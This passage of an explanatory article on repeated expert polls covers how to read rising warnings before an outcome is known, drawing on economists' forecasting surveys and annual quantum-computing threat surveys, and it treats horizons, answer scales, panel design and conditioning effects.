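# Repeated expert polls: when a rise in warnings is evidence before the outcome is known

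## What a repeated expert poll is, and the case for running one

A repeated expert poll is a survey in which organisers ask experts the same question at intervals about an event that has not yet happened. Each round is called a wave. Some organisers question the same people, known as a panel, in every wave. Others draw a fresh sample each time, which statisticians call a repeated cross-section. Many polls combine the two, keeping a core group of experts and changing the rest. Readers of the results have to decide how much a rise in warnings should count as evidence while the outcome is still unknown.

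The longest-running expert polls are of economists. Joseph Livingston, a newspaper columnist, started the oldest continuous survey of economists' expectations in 1946. The Philadelphia Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, now runs it as the *Livingston Survey*. The Philadelphia Fed also runs the *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, a quarterly poll that dates from 1968. Its questions have always included the chance that US output will fall in the coming quarters. Croushore and Stark (2019), in *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, recount that David Leonhardt of the *New York Times* turned the answers into an "Anxious Index" in 2002 by plotting the average probability of a fall in output in the quarter after each survey. The index usually rises during recessions and sometimes before them.

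A younger series concerns quantum computers. Every year since 2019, Mosca and Piani have asked specialists how likely somebody is to build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours (*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*). Such a machine would break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. The experts estimate the likelihood within the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. A recession forecast can be checked in little more than a year, but most of the quantum forecasts will stay open for much longer, as will AI researchers' forecasts about advanced AI. Until the outcomes are known, much of what researchers can study is how the forecasts change between waves.

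### How many experts warn, and how strongly

An organiser can track both how many experts warn and how strongly they warn, and the two need not rise or fall together. Suppose that ten experts take part in each wave, that those who put the chance of the event at 20% or more count as warning, and that the rest answer 5%.

| | Experts who warn | Probability each of them gives | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
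| First wave | 4 | 50% | 23% |
| Second wave, if the alarm spreads and weakens | 6 | 35% | 23% |
| Second wave, if the alarm narrows and hardens | 3 | 65% | 23% |

Between waves, the number of experts who warn can rise by half, or fall while the remaining warnings become firmer, without changing the average. The count also depends on what probability the organiser counts as a warning. In the 2024 quantum wave, 17 of the 32 experts put the ten-year chance at 5% or more, but only 10 put it at about 50% or more, so the organiser could report from the same answers that most experts warn or that fewer than a third do.

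"Confidence" is an ambiguous word for the strength of a warning, because an expert who moves from 5% to 50% gives a much stronger warning but becomes less sure what will happen. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 at 5% and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50%. A stronger warning therefore means more uncertainty until the probability reaches 50%, and less after that. Early warnings of rare events are mostly below 50%, so a headline that experts are "increasingly certain" of a disaster is often wrong even when their probabilities have risen.

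### Disagreement and uncertainty

Forecasters call the mean or median of the answers in one wave the consensus forecast. The name is misleading because organisers can compute an average even when the experts disagree. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, distinguished two kinds of spread that economists had been treating as one. Disagreement is the spread between different experts' forecasts. Uncertainty is the spread of one expert's own probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Zarnowitz and Lambros point out that each can be high or low whatever the level of the other, so experts may give similar forecasts that none of them trusts much, or very different forecasts that each of them is confident in.

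An average forecast can hide whether forecasters are uncertain or disagree with each other. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, give an example with two forecasters of inflation. Forecaster A is certain that inflation will fall between 2 and 3 percent, and forecaster B is certain that it will fall between 3 and 4 percent. The averaged distribution puts half the probability in each interval. If both forecasters then split their probability evenly between the two intervals, the averaged distribution stays the same, even though both have become uncertain and now agree.

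The arithmetic makes plain what has happened. The variance of the averaged distribution is the sum of two parts:

variance of the average = mean of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose forecasters A and B each spread their probability evenly within any interval. If A is certain of the interval from 2 to 3 and B is certain of the interval from 3 to 4, each forecast has a variance of 1/12, and the difference between their means of 2.5 and 3.5 adds 1/4, for a total of 1/3. If both split their probability equally between the two intervals, each forecast has a variance of 1/3 and their means are the same, so the total is again 1/3. The averaged distribution is identical in both cases, so it can't be used to separate disagreement between the forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

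In real forecasts, disagreement between forecasters has grown while the typical forecaster's own uncertainty shrank. Engelberg and colleagues found that in the first quarter of 2004, almost every respondent to the Survey of Professional Forecasters gave a central estimate of inflation for the year between 1 and 2 percent. Two years later the central estimates ranged from about 1.8 to 4.4 percent, yet the typical respondent's uncertainty, measured by the width of the middle half of their own distribution, had shrunk slightly, from about 1.2 percentage points to 1. Some of the change may come from new members, since the panel grew sharply in 2005. Zarnowitz and Lambros also found that the spread between point forecasts tends to understate the uncertainty that the forecasters themselves report, so readers cannot take a tight cluster of forecasts as a sign of certainty.

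An average can also hide disagreement when experts are polled about a yes-or-no event. An average of 50% can come from two people who both say 50%, or from one who says 0% and one who says 100%. In the second case one of them is badly wrong, and it is worth finding out what each of them knows. Engelberg and colleagues recommend that organisers publish a plot with one point per forecaster, showing the central estimate on one axis and the uncertainty on the other. For a yes-or-no question, a list of the individual probabilities serves the same purpose.

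### Why put the question again

A single wave has a weakness that no increase in its size will cure. Experts differ in temperament, and a field as a whole may lean towards hope or gloom. Write the answer of expert *i* in wave *t* as

*f*(*i*, *t*) = *s*(*t*) + *b*(*i*) + *e*(*i*, *t*)

where *s* is the probability that the evidence of the time supports, *b* is the expert's standing optimism or pessimism, and *e* is noise. The average of one wave contains *s* plus the average of *b*, and nobody can tell from that wave alone how much is which. If the same experts answer again and their attitudes have not changed, *b* drops out of the difference between the waves, and what remains is the change in *s* plus noise. Take three experts whose attitudes add −10, +5 and +20 percentage points, and let the evidence move from supporting 20% to supporting 28%. Leaving noise aside, the averages are 25%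 and 33%. Both are five points too high, but the rise of eight points is right.

Mosca and Piani give two reasons for comparing waves. The first is that differences between years are "conceivably less dependent on the baseline attitude of the pool of experts". The second is that experts grow more or less hopeful as circumstances change and results come in, so a change in sentiment may indicate that the technology itself is speeding up or slowing down.

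The cancellation depends on certain conditions, including that each forecaster's attitudes stay stable. Engelberg and colleagues correlated forecasters' answers with their own earlier ones. For uncertainty, the correlation was 0.59 after one year and still 0.55 after four, so boldness and caution look like lasting traits. One respondent never used more than three of the ten intervals for his inflation forecast, while another never used fewer than three and often used all ten. For the central estimates, the correlation was 0.48 after one year and only 0.11 after four. A tendency to expect high inflation is evidently less durable, so a comparison across four years may reflect changes in attitude as well as new evidence.

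The attitude also has to add a fixed number of percentage points, which is doubtful for probabilities near zero. Suppose that a new result leads every expert to double their odds of the event. An expert who began at 2% moves to about 4%, and one who began at 40% moves to about 57%. The same evidence moved the first expert by two points and the second by seventeen, so a pool of sceptics will show a smaller rise than a pool of enthusiasts. Comparing log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) would remove the difference.

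Mosca and Piani themselves warn that changes in who answers, chance fluctuation in a small pool and wide answer brackets can produce false signals. Even a real rise doesn't always mean that progress has sped up. They ask about the next ten years, and that window moves forward with each wave, so an expert who has always expected the machine in the late 2030s will raise his ten-year figure because the date is getting closer. When they lined up their waves by calendar year, the estimates were roughly consistent, and they concluded that the experts saw steady progress.

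None of this would matter much if people could wait for the outcome. Often they cannot, and Mosca has put the reason into an inequality that bears his name. An organisation is exposed if

*T*(shelf life) + *T*(migration) > *T*(threat)

that is, if the years for which its data must stay secret, plus the years it needs to replace its encryption, exceed the years until an attacker has the machine. The shelf life counts because an attacker can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. Say that the data must stay secret for ten years and that the replacement takes six. The organisation then needs sixteen years' notice. If its best estimate of the threat is eighteen years, it has two in hand; if a new wave persuades it that fourteen is nearer the mark, it is already two years late. By the time the machine exists, every forecast about it will be easy to score and the data will be gone.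 Mosca and Piani have a commercial interest in this conclusion, and they declare it: both work for evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe security products. But the inequality is only arithmetic, and it holds for any danger that takes longer to prepare for than to arrive.

Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate subcommittee in 2010 that the Fed had added questions to the Survey of Professional Forecasters to judge better how likely severe outcomes were. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, says that predicting quantum computers is neither his job nor his expertise. His job does include assessing risk for users, and he uses the experts' tightening deadlines as his guide. However, the experts he cites chose to speak up. The organisers of a poll also ask experts who may see no cause for alarm, which is a good reason to prefer a poll to a collection of public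 warnings.

### The objection that opinion lags behind measurement

When a field moves fast, an expert's answer may be out of date before anyone reads it. Marin Ivezic made this criticism in April 2026 of the latest quantum survey, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, which put the averaged chance that a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 within ten years at 28 to 49 percent. In a commentary with the same title as the report, Ivezic (2026) called opinion a "lagging indicator" when the underlying science is accelerating. The experts had cited a May 2025 paper by Craig Gidney, who estimated that fewer than a million physical qubits (the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer) would be enough to break RSA-2048. In the weeks after the survey closed, several teams published lower requirements, one of them below 100,000 on aggressive assumptions. Ivezic would rather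 track engineering quantities, such as the number of error-corrected qubits and the number of operations per second, and update the assessment whenever a laboratory reports a result.

He runs a consultancy and promotes his own measurement framework, so he is no more impartial than the people he criticises. But the point about timing still holds. Google brought its deadline for replacing vulnerable encryption forward to 2029, and the digital-rights group EFF attributes the change to two new technical papers. Anyone waiting for the next annual wave of the poll would have heard about this later.

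Part of the lag comes from the poll's schedule, though, and organisers can shorten that part. The Philadelphia Fed gives its forecasters little more than a week to reply. In one wave that Croushore and Stark describe, it published the results three days after the deadline. It then polls again the next quarter.

A harder problem for Ivezic's alternative is that measurements do not yield a date until somebody decides what they imply. In his own *CRQC Readiness Benchmark (Q-Day Estimator)* (CRQC stands for cryptographically relevant quantum computer), users enter three engineering quantities and an annual growth factor, which they may adjust to their "own view of roadmaps". The growth factor is a forecast, so the resulting date depends on a forecast too, although Ivezic adds a disclaimer that the result is not a prediction.

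Interpreting the new estimates of machine size also takes judgement. In Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, Maria Violaris, a physicist who took no part in the research, comments on two designs by a team called Oratomic. One mostly assumes components that leading laboratories have already shown to work separately. The other is faster but depends on more speculative assumptions that need future innovation. The article also gives a figure of 100,000 qubits for breaking RSA-2048 in 97 days. Such a machine would still be a serious security concern, but it would not count as the event in Mosca and Piani's question, which sets a limit of 24 hours.

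Extrapolating from past progress runs into the same difficulty. Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel tried it for quantum computing in 2020 and described their result as evidence that could supplement expert opinion. Mosca and Piani add that the field is young, so the record to extrapolate from is short. Somebody still has to judge whether the recent pace will hold, and a poll collects that judgement from many specialists at once. If the answers lag behind an accelerating field, they are more likely to understate the change than to show a change that hasn't happened.

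## Writing the question and building the panel

Before the first wave, an organiser has to choose the forecast period, define the event, set the answer format and pick the experts. If any of these changes later, the average can move even if no expert has changed their mind. The period needs particular care because it can move the average even when the question's wording stays the same.

### Rolling horizons and fixed dates

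Organisers can use a rolling horizon, asking about the same number of years ahead in each wave so that the end date moves forward, or a fixed date, asking about the same calendar year every time.

Suppose an expert expects the event around 2040, and his uncertainty about the date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 years. In 2025 the organiser asks him how likely the event is within ten years. His distribution puts 26.6% of the probability before 2035. But 3.0% lies before 2025, and he knows by now that the event did not happen then, so he drops that part and rescales the rest:

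(0.266 − 0.030) / (1 − 0.030) = 24%

In 2030 the organiser repeats the question. The ten years now end in 2040, the middle of his distribution, and the part that he has to drop has grown to 10.6%:

(0.500 − 0.106) / (1 − 0.106) = 44%

His answer has almost doubled. All he has learned in five years is that the event has not happened yet, which he expected anyway.

A second expert thinks the event has a 5% chance of happening in any year, however long people have already waited. If the organiser asks her in 2025 how likely it is to happen by 2035, she answers 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. In 2030, with five years left, she answers 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. A reader of that series would think she had become less worried.

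| Expert's unchanged belief | "Within ten years", 2025 and 2030 | "By 2035", 2025 and 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival around 2040, give or take 8 years | 24%, then 44% | 24%, then 18% |
| A 5% chance every year | 40%, then 40% | 40%, then 23% |

The fixed-date answer falls for both experts, and it would fall for any other expert who kept to his view. If *F*(*y*) is the probability that he first gave to arrival by year *y*, his answer in year *t* about a date *D* is

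[*F*(*D*) − *F*(*t*)] / [1 − *F*(*t*)] = 1 − [1 − *F*(*D*)] / [1 − *F*(*t*)]

and this can only shrink as *t* advances, so long as the event hasn't happened. A rise in fixed-date answers from the same experts therefore can't come from the calendar, whereas a rise in rolling answers can.

Economists call this the distinction between fixed-event and fixed-horizon forecasts. In *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts*, Yetman (2018) argues that fixed-event forecasts, such as forecasts of inflation in 2017, are better for seeing how expectations respond to news. The outcome is the same in every wave, so any change in the forecast must come from a change in expectations. This is right for inflation, which will have some value whatever happens in the meantime. When an event may never happen, the organiser also has to allow for the years that have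 passed without it.

Fixed dates also have a drawback, because the horizon shrinks with each wave. Yetman warns that disagreement may not be comparable between waves, since forecasters know most of what will determine the year's figure by December but not in January. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Measures of Multi-horizon Uncertainty from Survey Density Forecasts*, make a similar complaint about the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Its members give most of their probability distributions for the current and the next calendar year, so the horizon changes in every round, which limits how far policymakers can use the answers. A rolling horizon is better for comparing the spread of opinion over time, and it also suits anyone who has to plan. An organisation that needs sixteen years' notice always wants to know about the next sixteen years.

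Asking for both forms of forecast is better than converting one into the other afterwards. Economists commonly estimate a twelve-month forecast by taking a weighted average of the forecasts for this calendar year and the next. Yetman tested this method on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members give both quarterly and annual forecasts, by using the quarterly ones to calculate each member's true twelve-month forecast. The approximation was off by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on average, about a tenth of the inflation rate. His own correction removed only 13% of the error.

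For a yes-or-no event, asking both fixed-date and rolling questions need not lengthen the questionnaire much. If an organiser asks in 2025 for the probability of the event by 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2050, the first three answers are also the five-, ten- and fifteen-year forecasts. Asking about the same years again in 2030 creates a fixed-date series, and the answer for 2040 is the new ten-year forecast. For polls between 2025 and 2030, the organiser needs to add one rolling question.

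Another reason to ask about several dates is that researchers who come to understand an obstacle better may grow more confident that somebody will overcome it, but also that this will take a while, as Mosca and Piani point out. Their probabilities then fall for near dates and rise for distant ones. One of the quantum experts gave no probability above 50% at any horizon, because he expected that within 20 to 25 years researchers would either have succeeded or have found out what stops them. An organiser who asked only about the next ten years would miss both patterns.

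The quantum series shows how much a ten-year estimate can rise just because each new survey's window ends a year later. Mosca and Piani ask experts to choose among probability brackets, and one of their averages counts each answer at the top of its bracket. By that measure, the ten-year figure was 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023, according to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*. It reached 34% in 2024 and 49% in the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. The 2024 answers, averaged the same way, give 14% for five years, 34% for ten and 62% for fifteen, so the curve climbs by five to six points a year after the ten-year mark. If all the experts had kept to their forecasts, the ten-year figure would still have risen to about 38 or 39% a year later.

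This estimate is rough, because it treats the average as one person's forecast and draws straight lines between the horizons. Still, it attributes four or five of the fifteen points to the calendar, leaving about ten that need another explanation. The calendar alone could have produced the rises of four and three points in the two previous years, if the curve had a similar slope then.

The same arithmetic applies when comparing forecasts for the same calendar year. Mosca and Piani compare a five-year forecast from 2024 with a ten-year forecast from 2019, since both refer to 2029. Suppose an organiser makes the same kind of comparison in 2029, using the 2024 answers for 2034, and the machine has still not been built. Experts who had not changed their minds would then give about (0.34 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) = 23% for 2034, down from 34% in 2024.

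### Definitions and answer scales

If a question is vague, experts may forecast different events. Mosca and Piani decided against asking when there will be "useful" quantum computers, because one expert might picture a few dozen physical qubits and another thousands of error-corrected qubits. Their question specifies the task and a time limit of 24 hours. A specific definition also keeps the event the same from one poll to the next. If they had asked about breaking "widely used encryption", the event would have changed as organisations adopted the quantum-safe standards that the US standards agency issued in 2024.

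Mosca and Piani have kept the main question and its answer options unchanged since 2019, but they have changed other questions. In earlier waves they asked which kinds of hardware might deliver a certain type of machine within 15 years. In 2024 they asked instead which might deliver about 100 error-corrected qubits within ten years, and cold atoms overtook trapped ions in the experts' ranking. Mosca and Piani credit recent experiments, and cold atoms had already been gaining in previous waves, but the shorter horizon could also have helped.

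The answer scale deserves as much thought as the definition. Mosca and Piani's seven brackets are uneven. The lowest covers everything under 1%, while the middle one, "about 50%", covers 30% to 70%. They chose uneven brackets because the experts cannot be precise, and because a risk manager cares more about a rise past 1% than about a rise from just under 30% to just over. But with these brackets, small changes of mind can look large. Someone who puts the chance at 25 to 35% may reasonably tick "under 30%" one year and "about 50%" the next. If the organiser counts each answer as the top of its bracket, this expert appears to have moved from 30% to 70%. In a wave of 26 experts, one such switch adds 1.5 percentage points to the average, and three add 4.6.

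In 2024 Mosca and Piani also invited the 32 experts to give a single number, and 12 did. A new poll would do better to ask everyone for a number from the start and to accept decimals below 1%, since early warnings of rare events often fall in that range.

Brackets can also suggest an answer. Kim and Binder (2023), in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, studied a monthly poll in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks US households about future inflation. Each respondent first names a figure and then spreads probability over brackets, which are narrow near zero and end at 12% inflation and 12% deflation. Almost a third of first-time respondents named a figure outside that range. Their bracket answers implied notably lower inflation than the figures they had named, and Kim and Binder suggest that people infer from the brackets where most of the probability ought to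 go. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) adds that fixed brackets create a growing bias when inflation rises. Experts are harder to lead than households, but giving them six brackets for the next thirty years and one for everything later still hints that most of the probability belongs in the next thirty years.

### Changing the wording without losing the series

Eventually an organiser will have a good reason to change the question. In a commentary on the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Ivezic argues that RSA-2048 is no longer the best target to ask about, since much internet security depends on elliptic-curve encryption, which a smaller quantum computer could break. Keeping the old question preserves the comparison with earlier waves but measures a slightly outdated danger. Official statisticians have long faced the same choice. In *Measuring Discontinuities in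 Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys*, van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2020) note that the need for comparable figures is often an argument for leaving a survey unchanged as long as possible. But they consider redesigns inevitable and want statisticians to measure the break that each one causes.

Suppose the experts averaged 20% under the old wording. In the next wave, all 60 get a new wording and average 33%. The 13-point rise might reflect new evidence, the new wording or both, and no later analysis of these answers can separate the two effects. Answers from before and after a change in definition therefore can't be treated as one series. Wording can change answers considerably, as it has in surveys of AI researchers.

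When a question's wording changes, an overlap wave separates the effect of the new wording from any change in opinion. The organiser randomly gives half the experts the old wording and half the new. If the last wave averaged 20%, and in this one the old wording averages 23% and the new wording 33%, then opinion has risen by only three points and the new wording adds about ten. Because the experts were assigned at random, any other differences between the halves should be due to chance.

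To join the two series, it is safer for the organiser to adjust every later result in log-odds than to subtract ten points from it. Subtracting points fails at the ends of the scale, where a new result of 8% would become −2%. The gap between 33% and 23% is 0.5 in log-odds, and subtracting 0.5 turns 8% into 5% and 60% into about 48%.

A parallel run with a small panel measures the break imprecisely. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two groups of 30 has a standard error of 25 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or 6.5 points. The true break behind the estimate of ten points could then easily be anywhere from zero to more than twenty. *Measuring discontinuities* (2017), a discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, reports that even national statistical offices can seldom afford a parallel run large enough for the precision they want. Without any overlap,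 they must rely on time-series models to separate the real change from the effect of the redesign. A poll with seven annual waves has too few points for such a model to be much use.

The organiser of a small expert poll can avoid this problem by asking every expert both wordings, in random order, and comparing each expert's two answers. If the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of ten points across experts, the average difference for 60 experts has a standard error of 1.3 points. Experts may keep their second answer close to their first, so the organiser should check the result against the first answers alone. The organiser can also ask both wordings again in the next wave. In *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection*, Smith et al. (2024) describe a gradual procedure of this kind, in which statisticians try the new method on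 a small part of the sample, extend it if no major break appears, and keep a small part on the old method to the end. They warn that this is hard to run when interviewers have to handle different questionnaires, which isn't a problem for an online poll.

### Three kinds of panel

The organiser can use a repeated cross-section, a fixed panel with the same members throughout, or a rotating panel. In a rotating panel, each expert serves for a set number of waves, and in every wave one group leaves and another joins.

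| | Precision of the measured change | Drop-out | Coverage of new experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-section | Lowest, because the two samples differ in temperament | Does not build up, though people still refuse | Full, if the list is current |
| Fixed panel | Highest | Builds up with every wave | None |
| Rotating panel | Nearly as high if most members stay | Limited, because terms are short | Partial, with a delay |

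The fixed panel gives the most precise estimate of change because the experts' standing attitudes cancel out between waves. The gain in precision is larger when each person's answers agree more closely from one wave to the next.

A fixed panel gives this precision, but it shrinks over time. If 85% of the members return each year, 44% of the original panel is left after five years and 20% after ten, and those who remain may not resemble those who left. Even if nobody drops out, the panel ages. A panel of quantum specialists from 2019 contains nobody who entered the field through the advances of the past few years, and some of those newcomers may know the most about how near the event is.

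A repeated cross-section avoids both problems. In a small field, however, it partly resembles a panel because the samples overlap. If the organiser draws 60 people at random from the same 150 qualified people each time, about 24 of those in one wave will also be in the next. The organiser should record who they are, because they form a small panel without any extra recruiting.

Rotating panels are the usual compromise in official statistics. Van den Brakel and Krieg say in *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities* that national statistical institutes use them widely, for instance in labour-force surveys. The New York Fed also uses one for its poll of about 1,300 households, in which respondents stay for up to twelve months and about 150 join each month. In an expert poll with 60 places and five-wave terms, 12 people would leave after each wave and 48 would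 stay. But van den Brakel and Krieg also describe rotation group bias, a systematic difference in answers between groups that have been in the panel for different lengths of time. Rotation doesn't cause this difference, which is just as likely in a fixed panel, but nobody can see it there because all the members have served equally long.

For their hybrid panel, Mosca and Piani try to keep the 2019 respondents and also approach others from a list of more than a hundred leading experts. By 2024, 14 of the original group had answered every wave, and Mosca and Piani plot this group separately. But the panel has shrunk. Ivezic counts 37 respondents in 2023, 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. The 2025 wave also had no experts working in China, unlike the 2024 wave, although the experts named China as the most likely challenger to North America's lead.

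### Letting the panel grow

Organisers often want a larger pool, especially when a field expands or the poll becomes well known. Adding people is harmless if they come from the same population as the existing members, and organisers can do a lot to ensure this.

The organiser needs a written definition of who counts as an expert, and should apply it again before every wave. "Author of at least two papers on quantum error correction in the past three years" is suitable because two people working separately would compile the same list from it. "Leading authority" is too subjective, since judgements of who is leading may drift towards people in the news. The definition must not refer to anyone's opinion about the event. An organiser who later adds another kind of expert, such as engineers at companies, should report the new group's answers separately for a few waves.

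The organiser should choose whom to invite from the list at random. Volunteers and personal recommendations are easier to get, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do, and a poll famous for alarming results will attract volunteers who are alarmed. Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert panels*, recruited health-care specialists through two researchers' professional networks and asked those people to nominate others. That was adequate for testing a method of discussion, but in a poll that measures a trend, each round of nominations could bias the pool a little more.

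Every member needs a permanent number and a record of the wave in which he joined, so that the organiser can compare the newcomers of 2027 with older members who answered at the same time. Yetman quotes a warning that the early records of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which had other organisers until 1990, may use the same number for different forecasters. Some members apparently drop out for a long time and then return, and nobody can check whether they are the same people because the paper files are gone. The organiser should also record each member's employer in every wave. Several of Mosca and Piani's academic respondents have since joined or founded companies, so a panel's interests can change even if its membership stays the same.

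As well as recruiting newcomers, the organiser should invite a core group of members to every wave, however large the pool becomes. This group is the fixed sub-panel for comparisons over the whole life of the poll. If he lets the longest-serving members drop out, too few may be left for those comparisons by the time the series is long enough to be interesting.

Finally, he has to record everyone who declines or doesn't reply. Khodyakov and colleagues contacted 259 people, of whom 119 agreed to take part and 79 completed the last round, although the whole exercise lasted only three weeks. When half of those invited don't reply, the result can be far from the opinion of the field. If 60 experts are invited, 30 reply, and 12 of these warn, then 40% of the replies contain a warning, but the share among all 60 could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The reasons for refusing matter too. Some candidates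 told Mosca and Piani that they had no time, which probably has little to do with their forecasts, while others cited their employer's policy. If the companies closest to building the machine are also the strictest about what their staff may say, the poll loses its best-informed members, and could lose more of them as the event approaches.

### How being asked changes the answer

People who know that somebody will ask them about inflation again next month may start to notice prices. Survey researchers call the effect of earlier participation on later answers panel conditioning. It adds a term to the model of an expert's answer:

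*f*(*i*, *t*) = *s*(*t*) + *b*(*i*) + *c*(*k*) + *e*(*i*, *t*)

where *c*(*k*) is the effect of answering for the *k*-th time. When an organiser compares two waves from the same expert, the standing attitude *b* cancels but *c* does not. In a fixed panel where everyone joined together, *k* rises by one for everyone whenever *t* does, so no analysis can tell conditioning from a change in the evidence.

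The New York Fed's poll has new entrants every month, which allowed Kim and Binder to estimate the effect of experience. They compared each respondent's answers over time, adjusted for the individual and the calendar quarter, and attributed the remaining change to experience. People who drop out differ from people who stay, so the main analysis covers only those who completed all twelve interviews. The results were similar when Kim and Binder included everyone.

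After one interview, respondents' average forecast of inflation over the next year fell by 1.2 percentage points, and by the twelfth it was 2.6 points lower than at the start. Their uncertainty, measured by the width of the middle half of each respondent's own distribution, was 34% lower. Households usually overestimate inflation, and by the twelfth interview their average error had shrunk by 4.3 points.

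The fall in uncertainty is the more troubling result for anyone who tracks warnings. If experts react at all as these households did, panel members will report more certainty each year because they have had more practice, and readers will think the evidence has become clearer.

The effect is probably weaker among experts. Respondents who were very uncertain at the start changed most, with an immediate drop of 2.2 points among the most uncertain quarter, while those who were fairly certain changed little. Better-educated people and those who understood inflation also changed less than others. Kim and Binder found little effect when the questions were about people's own earnings, which they follow anyway. Executives in a quarterly survey of US firms had lowered their forecasts by only 0.2 to 0.3 points after six months, against 2.2 points among the households. These results fit the idea that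 a survey makes people pay attention to something they had ignored, and specialists already pay attention to their own subject. But a specialist in quantum hardware may never have thought about a probability for 2045 before being asked for one, so the first answer in particular may be unstable.

Kim and Binder consider another explanation, that people's beliefs stay the same and they only get better at expressing them. In that case, experienced members' answers reflect what the field believes more accurately than new members' answers do. But if the survey has led experienced members to study the question, they no longer represent colleagues who never took part, although their forecasts may be better. Kim and Binder think learning is more likely, because the gap between new and repeat respondents varies with economic events, but they can't rule out the other explanation.

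Kim and Binder show that, because of this variation, a rotating panel does not always remove the effect of conditioning from comparisons between months. Economists at the New York Fed have argued that it should, because a steady flow of people in and out keeps the average level of experience constant, so conditioning affects every month equally. But when the price of oil halved in 2014, newcomers' expectations responded about 50% more strongly to petrol prices than those of the most experienced respondents. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, newcomers expected inflation of 11.5% on average, and everyone else expected 2.4%.

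An uneven flow of newcomers makes the problem worse. With about 12% newcomers, as in the New York Fed's poll, those two figures combine to an average of 3.5%. If the organisers had been enlarging the panel that month, so that half the respondents were new, the average would have been 7%, even with everyone's opinions the same. Kim and Binder advise recruiting more newcomers for each wave and inviting only some of them back, so that researchers can analyse new and repeat participants separately.

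The organiser of an expert poll can measure conditioning by also randomising when people join. The organiser draws 40 names from the list, invites a random 20 now, and keeps the other 20 for the next wave. In that wave, the only difference between the two groups is that one has answered before, so the gap between their averages estimates the conditioning effect. With groups this small, only a large effect will be detectable in a single wave, and the organiser will have to pool results from several waves to detect a smaller one.

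### Showing the experts earlier results

Some organisers want the experts to influence one another. In the Delphi method, they collect anonymous answers, show participants how the group answered, often allow some discussion, and then ask again. The aim is to bring out reasons that only a few people know.

Khodyakov and colleagues ran the process on four panels at once, so they could see whether separate groups reach the same conclusions. They randomly divided 119 specialists into two panels of about 20 and two of about 40, balancing researchers and practitioners. The participants rated eleven possible features of "continuous quality improvement", a term that health researchers use inconsistently. They then saw the median and quartiles of their own panel's ratings, discussed them anonymously online for a week, and rated the features again.

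Disagreement within the panels fell in 36 of 43 comparisons, but the panels did not move closer to each other. A feature counted as important if more than two-thirds of a panel rated it so. All four panels gave the same verdict on seven of the eleven features before the discussion and on five afterwards. Agreement between the panels after the discussion was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The drop from seven to five may be due to chance, because the smaller panels had only ten people left by then and a single vote could reverse a verdict. But participants had clearly moved towards the middle of whichever panel they were in, as people also do in experiments on social influence.

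A repeated poll becomes a slow Delphi exercise once the organiser publishes the first wave, because experts learn what their colleagues think before they answer again. If the spread of answers then narrows, the evidence may have grown clearer, or the experts may have drifted towards the published average. Organisers can't prevent this drift without keeping the results secret, which would defeat the purpose of most polls. They can avoid adding to it by leaving earlier results out of the invitation and questionnaire, and they can ask at the end whether the expert remembers the last average. Newcomers who have never seen the results are also a useful comparison.

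An organiser can track the trend and also let the experts exchange reasons. In each poll, he first collects and stores a private answer from every expert, before any of them sees the others' answers or reasons. He can then circulate the results, let the experts argue, and ask for a second answer, but only the first, private answers should count towards the trend.

It is less clear whether experts should see their own previous answers. A reminder would prevent accidental switches between neighbouring brackets, but it might also encourage people to repeat themselves when they should think again. The cautious course is to show experts their previous answer only after they have given the new one, ask them to explain any large difference, and record comments such as "I had forgotten what I said".

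### How often to poll

Frequent waves pick up the effect of news sooner, but each one takes up the experts' time, and experts who tire of answering drop out. Mosca and Piani keep their questionnaire under half an hour and sometimes let people answer only the main question by email. Short intervals also seem to strengthen conditioning. In a long-running household survey by the University of Michigan, people answer at most twice, six months apart. Kim and Binder found an average difference of only 0.3 points between first and second answers in that survey, against 1.2 points after one month in the New York Fed's poll. The two surveys differ in other ways, so the interval may not explain the whole gap. Asking monthly about an event that is decades away is also of little use, because most of the movement from month to month will be noise.

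An organiser can get quarterly readings without polling anyone more than once a year, for example by dividing 120 experts at random into four groups of 30 and polling one group each quarter. Each quarterly average is less precise than an annual average of all 120, but a sudden shift will show within three months.

The organiser should keep the survey dates fixed. If he launches a wave whenever something dramatic happens, he will poll the experts when they are most alarmed, and the series will rise more than their settled opinion does. An extra wave after a breakthrough can be informative if he decided beforehand what kind of event would trigger one and reports it separately from the regular series. He should also record the date of every reply. Mosca and Piani mention that new results came out while the 2024 wave was open, including important ones on trapped ions that most respondents had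 not seen when they answered.

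## Separating changed minds from changed membership

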